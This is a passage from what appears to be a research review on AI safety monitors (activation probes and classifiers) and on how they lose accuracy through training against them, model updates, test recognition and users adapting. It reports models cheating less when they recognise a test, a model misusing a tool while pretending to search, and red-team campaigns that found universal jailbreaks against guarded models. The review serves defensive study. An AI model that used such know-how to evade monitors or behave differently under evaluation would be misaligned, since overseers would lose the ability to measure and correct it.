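With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. Updating the probes made the models much less harmful, and sets of 16 non-linear probes lowered the scores further, to 0.01 for Mistral and 0.05 for Llama. The numbers are noisy, since another evaluation in the paper gives 0.35 instead of 0.22 for the same Llama model on the same prompts.

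Although the models scored low on harmfulness, they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and often reinterpreted the request or produced broken text instead. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and another request produced little more than a list of numbers. Answers like these would be failures for a medicine assistant. The improvement was also fragile. After further training on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness score of one of the Llama models rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama with its standard safety training stayed at about 0.12.

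The honesty results were more encouraging. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly, Qwen's honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them, and its answers stayed coherent. The paper reports results with frozen probes only for harmfulness, so it doesn't show how much of the honesty gain came from updating the probes.

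### Whether the original probe still works

New probes separated harmful from harmless answers about as well after training as before, so the activations still contained information about harmfulness. This doesn't show that the original probe would still work as a monitor if developers reused it unchanged, because the new probes have different weights and thresholds.

The frozen condition shows how a monitor's recall can fall without a matching fall in AUROC. During training, the probe's scores fell for harmful and harmless answers alike, until the average harmful answer was on the safe side of the threshold. Suppose harmful answers score about +2, harmless ones score about −2 and the threshold is 0. If training lowers every score by 5, the groups move to −3 and −7. The AUROC stays the same, but recall drops to zero. Developers who noticed the problem could restore recall by moving the threshold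 to −5.

In the continuously updated condition, the direction of the probe's weights rotated by up to about 90 degrees. That suggests a larger change than a shift in scores, but the paper doesn't report how well the original probe ranked answers afterwards. The rotation alone doesn't settle the matter, because Wehner and Fritz found that probes trained on different samples from the same data pointed roughly 75 degrees apart even though they detected the same thing.

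Wehner and Fritz did check their original probes after training. They trained a small model, Gemma-3-1B, to produce less toxic text, using probes in two ways. In one, a probe chose the better and worse of several answers, and the model learned to prefer the better one. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, and the original probe had an AUROC of 0.977 afterwards. In the other, they trained the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty. The original probe's AUROC was then 0.942, compared with 0.974 after the same training without the penalty. Newly trained probes reached 0.973. The penalty had little effect on behaviour, since 35% of answers were toxic with it and 38% without it.

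They believe that the loss lowered all the scores but left most of their order unchanged, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. They ran each experiment only once, and the results were noisy. A probe can also become less accurate when the system isn't trained against it. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during ordinary training on programming tasks.

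Refitting is easier here than after the repairs described earlier, because developers can run old labelled answers through the new model without finding new failures. This corrects for changes in the activations, but it doesn't provide examples of new kinds of failure.

### The dispute over training on monitoring signals

Some researchers think developers should never train on the signals they need for monitoring. Critics call doing so "the most forbidden technique". They argue mainly that developers need a test that training hasn't influenced. If a model stops triggering a probe after being trained against it, the developers can't tell from that probe whether the misbehaviour has stopped or become harder to detect. Similarly, earlier experiments found that penalising a model's visible reasoning could make the reasoning look innocent while the misbehaviour continued. MacDermott considers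 training on a misalignment detector doomed but favours using one to choose among finished models.

Others think the answer depends on the method and should be settled by experiments. In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, Nanda (2026) points out that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that developers already train on models' outputs. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat activations differently. If good behaviour is easier to learn than evading the probe, training may produce good behaviour even when the probe is imperfect. One commenter on the post worries that companies will adopt a method that seems to remove misbehaviour, even if they have no independent detector to confirm that it does.

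Supporters of training on probes also disagree about refitting. Nanda worries that refitting a probe regularly could produce models whose activations are hard for any probe to read. If the probe is frozen during training, developers could probably fit a new one afterwards. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers found little sign of this problem. Only some later layers became harder to read, and only when the researchers fitted a new probe after every step. But their harmfulness training lasted just 50 steps, and much longer training might have a greater effect.

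As a compromise, the literature review proposes training on some measures and checking the result with others that are uncorrelated with them. Such measures may be hard to find. When Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against a language-model judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the runs they examined. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs. A separate monitor can therefore share the weaknesses of the one used in training, so developers have to measure how well it detects the trained model's failures before they rely on it.

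## When the model or its inputs change after testing

A probe can lose accuracy after release even if nobody trains the model on the probe's score. Developers fit a probe to one version of a model, but they routinely compress and fine-tune the models they serve. Users also ask questions that testers never tried.

### How ordinary updates affect a probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and ran the unchanged probes on the new activations. Each probe read the last token of a prompt and did one of four tasks:

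- Harmfulness probes detected harmful prompts.
- Privacy probes detected personal information.
- Refusal probes separated unsafe prompts from safe ones that merely sound unsafe.
- High-stakes probes detected high-stakes situations in synthetic prompts.

Some of the updates used quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. The others used fine-tuning. Duan used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Operators can keep the added weights separate or merge them into the model. A variant, QLoRA, trains them on top of a quantised model.

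With six layers and five versions of each probe, this made 2,520 comparisons. Duan decided in advance to count a loss of at least 0.05 AUROC as large and a probe whose AUROC fell below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three groups of methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
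| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The probes' tasks mattered nearly as much as the type of update. These results cover all the updates, including quantisation:

| Probe | Median AUROC before the update | Large drops | Median change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.85 | 57% | −7 points |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | 36% | −10 points |
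| High stakes | 0.98 | 21% | −12 points |
| Refusal | 0.99 | 8% | −3 points |

The high-stakes probes typically lost 0.014 AUROC but 12 percentage points of recall, so a small change in ranking can greatly reduce the recall of an alarm with a strict limit on false positives.

Fine-tuning seems to move the information that a probe needs rather than erase it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d widths apart. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If fine-tuning rotates the direction that separates the groups by an angle θ, and the activations vary equally in all directions, the old probe sees a separation of only

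d · cos θ

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 has a separation, d, of about 2.33. A rotation of 39 degrees reduces d to 1.81 and the AUROC to 0.90, which barely counts as a large drop. Recall at a 1% false positive rate falls from 50% to 30%. A new probe that followed the rotation would keep the original AUROC and recall.

The 2,520 comparisons are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they involve only two models and eight fine-tuning runs. Nobody knows whether probes on much larger models would lose more or less accuracy. Duan also counted all six layers equally, while a developer would choose a layer where the probe works well. On the other hand, many runtime monitors read the model's response, and in 12 comparisons, probes that read the response lost 0.082 AUROC, while those that read the prompt lost 0.030. The toxicity probe that Wehner and Fritz tested, however, stayed accurate after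 ordinary fine-tuning.

### Realigning the activations

Duan also tested a repair that needs no new labels:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the new one, and record both sets of activations.
2. Fit a map A that turns each new activation vector into an approximation of the old one.
3. In use, apply A to the new model's activations x′ and give the result to the old probe h, so that the score is h(Ax′).

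In a separate set of 216 comparisons, 111 probes had lost enough accuracy to need repair, and the map repaired all of them. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose back above 0.70. This standard was lenient, but the recovery was close to complete. Privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and harmfulness probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. When Duan deliberately mismatched the pairs of activations, the map made the probes worse, so the repair depends on matching the two models' activations prompt by prompt.

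This is more encouraging for detectors of harmful requests than for failure predictors. A harmful prompt stays harmful when the model changes, so Duan could use the same labels before and after each update. But whether a model fails on a question depends on the model. The better the map reconstructs the old activations, the closer the repaired probe's scores come to those it gave the old model, even if the new model fails on different questions.

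Suppose fine-tuning teaches the medicine assistant to calculate infants' doses correctly but makes it worse at doses for patients with kidney failure. A perfectly realigned probe would still flag the infant queries, pass the kidney queries and miss whatever it missed before. Developers could use realignment to restore a failure predictor quickly, but they would still need labelled answers from the new model to check the predictor's accuracy.

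### Fine-tuning after a successful search

Developers who find failures in testing usually fine-tune the model to remove them. If they then release the fine-tuned model, they will be monitoring it with a probe that guided the earlier tests but has never been tested on the new weights. If the search finds no failures, they can release the same weights, and the probe will fit the model as well as it did during testing. The old probe is therefore least certain to work after a search that finds failures. Quantising the tested model to make it cheaper to run is much less risky, though Duan still recommends spot checks.

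Duan's results are mixed on whether training on a behaviour does the most damage to probes for that behaviour. The harmfulness probes got worse mainly after safety training and lost only 0.017 AUROC after privacy training, but the refusal probes changed little even after safety training. Duan suggests that privacy training partly explains why the privacy probes did so badly. In the repair experiment, however, the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under every update tested, so the purpose of the training can't be the whole explanation. Developers would have to measure each probe again after the last round of fine-tuning.

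For a detector of harmful requests, this mostly means running the old labelled prompts through the new model. A developer with one model and a few probes can recheck them all, but a company that serves hundreds of customised models might not want to, so Duan trained another predictor to estimate which probes would lose the most accuracy. It used only information available before the update was evaluated, such as the type of update and the probe's original AUROC. When 30% of the probes could be rechecked, using the predictor to choose them found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler selection methods did. The predictor improved on simple averages when Duan withheld a type of update or a monitoring task from its training data, but gained little when Duan withheld one of the two models.

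Rechecking a failure predictor takes more work because someone has to label the new model's answers. Developers also need a new set of safe answers to set the threshold. For the medicine assistant, that is almost 6,000 answers after each round of fine-tuning.

### Live inputs differ from test inputs

A monitor can also let through more failures when neither it nor the model has changed. Before release, 1% of the medicine assistant's queries concern infants, and the assistant gives a dangerous dose in 9% of those and 0.01% of the rest. Assume that the monitor catches 92% of the dangerous doses for infants and 72% of the others, or 90% overall. If a children's hospital starts using the assistant and infant queries rise to 3% of the total, the results change as follows:

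| Per 100,000 queries | Dangerous doses | Missed by the monitor | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants are 1% of queries | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| Infants are 3% of queries | 280 | 24 | 91% |

Recall rises slightly, but the monitor misses more than twice as many dangerous doses. An operator who tracked only recall would think the monitor had improved.

Misbehaviour rates change during a release. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the median variation within a release of a ChatGPT model was larger than the median change from one release to the next. Changes in how people used the models may explain part of this, but OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during those releases.

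Test inputs can differ from live ones in more obvious ways. In the same study, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether recorded runs came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of live conversations. Its reasoning relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

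A failure predictor could learn to rely on the same features. If most of its examples of failure come from artificial tests and most of its harmless examples come from live traffic, it can tell them apart just by recognising tests. It would then give low scores to failures in ordinary conversations. This may be why Reflection AI's Beam probe did poorly on deployment data after training only on synthetic runs. A difference in length alone can be enough to cause errors, as it was for the Gemini probes on long prompts.

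OpenAI partly addresses this problem by replaying real conversations. Researchers take a conversation with an earlier model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. The copy that looked for tests labelled 5.12% of GPT-5.2's replays as tests, almost the same share as for live traffic. Developers could label the replayed responses and use them to train a failure predictor or set its threshold, although the study used them to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and to forecast overall rates.

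The replays' largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. The researchers estimate that with a perfectly realistic setup, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In one behaviour, GPT-5.4 uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2. A failure predictor trained on the flawed replays would have had only about a twentieth as many examples of this behaviour as live use produced.

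Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed. OpenAI had a language model imitate the responses of an agent's tools, with access to the original files and past tool responses. Another model, used to distinguish the simulated runs from real ones, picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

Replaying old conversations still reveals little about very rare failures. The researchers note that a million replayed conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. Replays also can't show how people will use a tool that the earlier model didn't have.

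### When the model recognises a test

Even a realistic set of questions can produce misleading labels if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. If it recognises a fraction r of test cases and fails at rate p_R on those and p_U on the others, testers will measure a failure rate of

r · p_R + (1 − r) · p_U

Suppose the medicine assistant checks its arithmetic more carefully when it recognises a test, so that on infant queries p_U is 9% and p_R is 1%. If testers use exam questions about infants and the assistant recognises 90% of them as a test, they will measure a failure rate of 1.8%. Suppose they also replay real conversations about kidney patients, which the assistant doesn't recognise as a test, and measure a failure rate of 4%. A predictor trained on these results would rank the kidney queries as riskier, although the infant queries fail more than twice as often in live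 use. Testers would then search the wrong group first, and a monitor with a threshold between 1.8% and 4% would miss the infant failures.

Recognition can change the ranking in this way because it can affect some kinds of question much more than others.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The task gave Anthropic's models a chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. A predictor trained on the 7% version would have few examples of cheating to learn from. The author calls the work very tentative. It tested one prompt change on one task, and the author picked that change because it had been the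 most revealing in earlier experiments.

Testing can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable live use. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose did. Giving the correct purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from giving an incorrect one. Developers therefore can't correct offline labels by assuming that every model behaves better in tests.

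In some settings, models now very often consider that they might be being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation. The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) also reports this figure.

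The 96% figure doesn't show that the model concluded each time that it was in a test, or that it behaved differently as a result. Nor does it show how often the same thought occurs in live use. If it occurred at the same rate there and had the same effect, it wouldn't bias the labels. The figure comes from one model in one test, so it doesn't establish a rate for developers' tests in general.

Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of transcripts, reviewers who examined the model's internal activity linked a concrete choice it made to its treating the situation as a test. But as cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

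Developers could find out by running the same cases with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, and checking whether the failures and the predictor's scores change together. If the model fails more often without those signs but the predictor's scores stay the same, the predictor will underestimate the risk in live use. Comparing runs in which the model considered whether it was being tested with runs in which it didn't would be a poor substitute. At a rate of 96%, only 40 of every 1,000 runs would be in the second group, and those might involve different kinds of task.

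## Users who adapt to the safeguard

Recall on a fixed test set measures how well a monitor catches inputs that were chosen without regard to it, but a determined user looks for inputs it misses. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests, and each new version of a request has an independent chance of getting through. Someone who tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and a person who learns from each refusal may do better.

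User adaptation matters most for deliberate misuse. A nurse has no reason to want a dangerous dose, so the medicine assistant's failures don't usually come from people trying to cause them. But honest users may adapt too. If the monitor keeps sending a nurse's questions to a pharmacist, the nurse may start wording them differently to get a faster answer. Unlike training, which can change how a model represents the same text, rewording changes the text and leaves the model and the monitor unchanged.

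### Changing an input at a cost

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this situation as a game between two players. The defender publishes a classifier. The user, who knows the classifier, can change an input from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 to the user and rejection is worth −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. A user whose input would be rejected therefore changes it only if

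c(x, y) < 2

Suppose a monitor scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 60. Users can change a request to lower its score, but each point they remove makes the answer less useful by 0.1 units. If they accept a loss of up to 2 units, they will lower the score by up to 20 points. A user whose request scores 75 will change it and lose 1.5 units, but a user whose request scores 85 would lose 2.5 units and so gives up. This effectively raises the threshold from 60 to 80. The defender can compensate by lowering the threshold to 40, so that requests that began above 60 need larger changes than users will accept.

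The table applies this to 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. Of the harmless requests, 200 originally score between 40 and 60, 80 between 60 and 80, and 20 above 80. The corresponding numbers for the harmful ones are 10, 50 and 40.

| Who adapts | Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 20 |
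| Everyone | 40 | 90 | 100 |
| Only harmful users | 40 | 90 | 300 |

Lowering the threshold restores the monitor's recall but affects 200 harmless users, who must change their requests or, if they don't know how, accept a refusal. The defence also depends on how much users value success. If they valued it at 10 instead of 2, they would find it worthwhile to lower their scores by up to 100 points, and no useful threshold would stop them.

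Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted threshold is close to optimal when the cost of changing an input depends only on the difference between a value for the original and a value for the new version. The threshold should apply to features that are expensive to change. For example, the number of books in a family's home predicts success at school, but a school that selected pupils by it would encourage parents to buy books without reading them. With more complicated costs, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a classifier that no small change would improve is probably intractable.

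Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. It outperformed a standard classifier once spammers adapted even slightly, including when the method misjudged how hard it would be for spammers to adapt. However, the researchers calculated how spammers would respond rather than observing real ones.

### How sharing exposes a predictor

Users of a language model usually don't know how the predictor scores their exchanges, so they have to search for gaps by trial and error. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust defence, because details can leak and outsiders can often work out a classifier's rules from its decisions. Using the predictor to guide testing makes leaks more likely, because testers, who may include contractors and outside evaluators, need to see its scores or at least its ranking. Runtime monitoring only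 has to reveal whether an exchange was blocked.

Publishing test results can have the same effect as a leak. If developers publish test cases with their scores, readers can see which confirmed failures scored low, and the monitor will probably miss similar cases. Readers learn this without sending anything to the live service, so they don't set off an alarm. Even a list of selected cases without scores gives some idea of what the predictor tends to miss.

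The risk depends on the type of predictor. Anyone with a copy of an assessor or text classifier can run it on new inputs, but a probe also needs the guarded model's activations. Developers can publish overall failure rates and keep individual scores private, although this makes their evaluations harder for others to check. Companies already withhold some details. Sharma and colleagues left out parts of their method for security reasons, and Kramár and colleagues didn't release the instructions for their automated attacker. None of these papers measures how much using a monitor in testing helps people evade it.

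### Finding weak spots before users do

Testing also lets developers find a monitor's weak spots first and train it on them. Sharma and colleagues added automatically generated attacks to their classifiers' training data and adapted the classifiers whenever they noticed a weakness during development. Training the language model itself on successful attacks worked less well in their early experiments. What the model learned often didn't carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

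An ordinary search guide is poorly suited to this task because it steers testers away from low-scoring failures. Testers need to search among the low-scoring cases.

How much this helps depends on whether testers and attackers find the same weak spots. Suppose each group finds half of them. If all weak spots are equally hard to find and the groups search independently, fixing what the testers find leaves attackers able to find 25% of the original weak spots. Now suppose half the weak spots are easy and each group finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each group finds 10%. Attackers can then find only 9% of the original total. Two predictors that do poorly on the same cases miss the same failures, but here the overlap helps the defender, because testers remove the weak spots that attackers would most likely have found. The calculation assumes that every fix works and creates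 no new weak spots.

### What red-teamers achieved against Claude's classifiers

In its tests, Anthropic mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. The company reasons that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to build a weapon, so one partial answer would be of limited use.

To test the first Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the guarded model to answer ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted if a language model judged that it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers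 to all ten questions, though nine got answers to more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, none got more than five.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so these results don't show that a usable safeguard would have resisted these attacks. Participants also had little reason to seek more detail once they had enough to be paid. However, they could resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed, and a real attacker wouldn't get that help. The choice of questions also affected the results. Only four reports met the half-detail standard on the hardest question, while more than 30 met it on the easiest.

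Anthropic then opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that an automated grader gave participants much quicker feedback than real attackers would have, and that it didn't update the classifiers during the week. The demonstration therefore shows how people can get past a monitor when it isn't updated and they can quickly check their results.

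Cunningham and colleagues ran similar tests on four later systems. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as the unguarded model gave.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
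| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None with the unguarded model's detail |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

The last system had the lowest rate, after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but the counts are too small to be sure that it is the most robust. If it were only as robust as the separate classifiers, red-teamers would find an average of about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the tests for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the rewards for universal jailbreaks and giving participants practice questions.

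The third system shows that universal jailbreaks can exist even when a search finds none. No jailbreak from the reward programme got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as the unguarded model, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for the last system, but acknowledged that no AI system on the market had a perfectly robust defence.

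### Adaptive attacks on the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues say their own methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their selected probe missed attacks rewritten as stories about five times as often as ordinary short ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the monitor, missed them more than twice as often.

The researchers also tested whether an automated attacker could learn from its failures. For each of 100 harmful requests, they gave it up to ten turns, with feedback after each, and repeated the process 20 times. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the monitor and obtained an answer at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. This excluded attacks that had merely made the request harmless.

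Learning from failures was no better than repeating the first step independently. With improved instructions, a single attempt succeeded 26% of the time. If every request had a 26% chance of success on each independent try, ten tries would succeed 95% of the time. If instead 26% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, ten tries would still succeed only 26% of the time. The true figure for ten tries must lie between the two, but the result suggests that a monitor's weakness depends on how many attempts it allows as well as on how clever the attacker is. The test involved only automated attackers, and skilled people may learn more from feedback.

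The Google and Anthropic results are compatible, because one team counted single harmful answers and the other counted methods that worked on most of a set of questions. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why the difference matters. If a project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. That assumes one try per step. If the attacker gets two independent tries at each step and can recognise a good answer, the chance rises to about 17%.

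### Stopping every attempt or limiting the user

A safeguard has to stop every attempt if a single answer would be enough to cause serious harm, because suspending the user afterwards would be too late, or if the operator doesn't know who its users are and so can't suspend them. Other safeguards can draw on a user's whole history. Anthropic says that outside the demonstration it could investigate people who repeatedly trigger its classifiers and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. Kramár and colleagues also suggest combining probes with measures aimed at users.

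Each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor described earlier. Without a limit, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the operator closes an account after three alarms, the chance of success before closure is about 3%. An attacker with 20 accounts would have about a 45% chance, so the limit works only if new accounts are hard to obtain.

The red-teaming figures suggest that an operator would have many chances to notice an attacker. The participant who found the one high-risk jailbreak in the last system reported spending 30 hours on it, which would be about 3,400 attempts at the test's average pace. Cunningham and colleagues counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so at least 170 of those attempts would have been refused. At the system's 0.05% flag rate on ordinary traffic, the same number of queries would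 produce about two refusals.

Closing accounts automatically would still punish some harmless users. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, about 1.4% of people who sent 1,000 harmless queries would set off three or more alarms if false alarms were independent. The share would be higher among people such as chemists, whose work resembles what the monitor flags. Operators could instead use repeated alarms to decide which accounts a person should review.

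Reviews can also discourage users from changing their requests. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds the risk of an audit to the strategic classification model. In the earlier example, suppose a user who changes a request has a 5% chance of being caught later and would then lose 20. The expected loss is 1, so the user will spend only 1 more on changing the request, which is enough for a drop of 10 points instead of 20.

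Sharing a predictor can weaken this kind of defence too. People who learn the monitor's weak spots from published scores or a leaked copy don't need hundreds of attempts on the live service, so they may set off no alarms and leave the operator with no suspicious history to review. Operators can partly compensate by having human reviewers check a random sample of unflagged exchanges, or by running a different predictor over stored exchanges, because neither check depends on the monitor raising an alarm.

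## Ways to share or divide the two jobs

Developers who need both a search guide and a runtime monitor can use one predictor for both, share only the failure labels, or keep the two separate. The table compares five arrangements, some of which can be combined.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predictor for both jobs, with random audits | Expert review of unflagged cases | Developers learn how often failures get past the monitor | The monitor keeps missing the same failures |
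| One set of failure labels, two predictors that read different things | A second predictor to train and maintain | Misses caused by the information one predictor lacks | Both miss failures that are absent from the labels |
| A monitor withheld from searching and repair | Testers lose its help | Repairs no longer favour the failures it would catch | Its misses may still overlap with the search guide's |
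| A predictor refitted and recalibrated after each repair | New labels for every version | Outdated weights and thresholds | Few examples of the failures that remain |
| Several monitors of different kinds | More false alarms | Failures that one kind of monitor can't detect | Failures that none of them detects |

### One predictor with random audits

In the simplest arrangement, developers train one predictor, use it to guide their tests, and then run it as the monitor. After release, experts check a random sample of the cases it didn't flag. The sample has to be random because developers have already fixed failures that the predictor helped them find, so the remaining failures mostly have low scores and don't trigger alarms.

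As with random testing before release, ruling out a failure rate of ε with 95% confidence takes about 3/ε cases with no failures. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged cases are failures, the experts must check about 30,000 of them and find no failures.

If they find one failure, they need about 47,000 cases to support the same claim, and if they find two, they need about 63,000. The undetected failure rate is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that are missed failures. It is slightly lower than the failure rate among unflagged cases, so the same bound covers it.

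For the medicine assistant, a pharmacist who spent two minutes on each answer would need 1,000 hours to check 30,000 answers. If pharmacists overlooked one dangerous dose in five, they would have to check 37,500. To pass reliably, a monitor also has to keep the failure rate well below the limit. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the sample will contain three failures on average and the monitor will pass only 5% of the time. At 14.5 per million, the rate that the assistant reached with an independent search guide, the monitor would pass about 65% of the time.

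Experts would find more failures per hour by checking only the cases just below the threshold, but they would learn nothing about the lowest-scoring ones. Importance sampling would let them favour the riskier cases, as long as every unflagged case has some chance of being selected.

An audit is better for measuring how many failures a monitor misses than for collecting enough of them to retrain the predictor. With a shared predictor, the medicine monitor misses 100 dangerous doses per million queries, so 30,000 checks would find about three, and finding 100 would take about a million checks. But the audit's guarantee holds even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as the queries are selected at random, the labels are correct, and the model, monitor and traffic stay the same.

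### Learning from live use

Developers would also like to use live failures to choose their next tests, but if the monitor blocks an action, they may never learn whether it would have failed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies this problem, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a court date only if the judge releases the defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) writes that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people are trying to improve.

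Let D = 1 mean that a case was allowed to proceed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on the observed outcomes estimates

P(failure | x, D = 1)

when developers want P(failure | x). The gap can be large. Suppose the medicine assistant would give a dangerous dose in 900 of 10,000 infant queries. The monitor blocks 828 of those answers and also 910 of the 9,100 harmless ones. Of the 8,262 answers that reach users, 72 are dangerous, a rate of 0.9% instead of 9%. A predictor retrained on these outcomes would underestimate the risk of infant queries tenfold. Testers would then neglect infant queries, and the retrained monitor might stop blocking the dangerous answers.

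Counting every blocked answer as a failure doesn't solve the problem, because it gives a rate of 18%, twice the true one, and trains the new predictor to repeat the old one's false alarms. False alarms can make up much of the data. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from monitors of AI agents, in four combinations of monitor and dataset. Between 39% and 58% of the alarms were for safe runs.

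Yan and colleagues trained a model to put likely false alarms first in a reviewer's queue. Their only labelled examples were safe runs that the monitor had passed. They warn that a model trained directly on these runs may reproduce the monitor's decisions, because the safe runs that the monitor flags look different from those it passes. Their method therefore shifts the examples towards the flagged runs. When reviewers could check only 5% of alarms, the method found a third more false alarms than the best competing method.

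If developers know only which answers the monitor blocked, the true failure rate for infant queries could be anywhere from 0.7% to 18%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded features, whether anyone observes the outcome must not depend on the outcome itself. Every kind of case must also have some chance of being observed, a condition called strict overlap. A monitor that blocks everything above a fixed threshold violates this condition.

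Developers can get the missing labels in several ways:

- **Silent trials.** The monitor scores live traffic but doesn't act, so every case runs to its end. Cunningham and colleagues measured their final system's flag rate this way. A flag rate alone doesn't reveal recall, so reviewers must also check samples of flagged and unflagged cases.
- **Private review.** The assistant finishes a blocked answer without showing it to the user, and a pharmacist checks it. This works when the output itself shows the failure. It doesn't work for a car that braked, because nobody can see whether it would have crashed.
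- **Random release.** The operator lets a small random fraction e of flagged cases proceed and gives each one a weight of 1/e. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a line of research in which decision-makers choose in this way which labels to collect. The paper's own method instead uses existing differences between decision-makers.

All three supply labels for cases that score above the threshold, and random review of low-scoring cases supplies labels for the rest. Developers need both sets of labels to train or calibrate a new predictor without copying the old one's errors.

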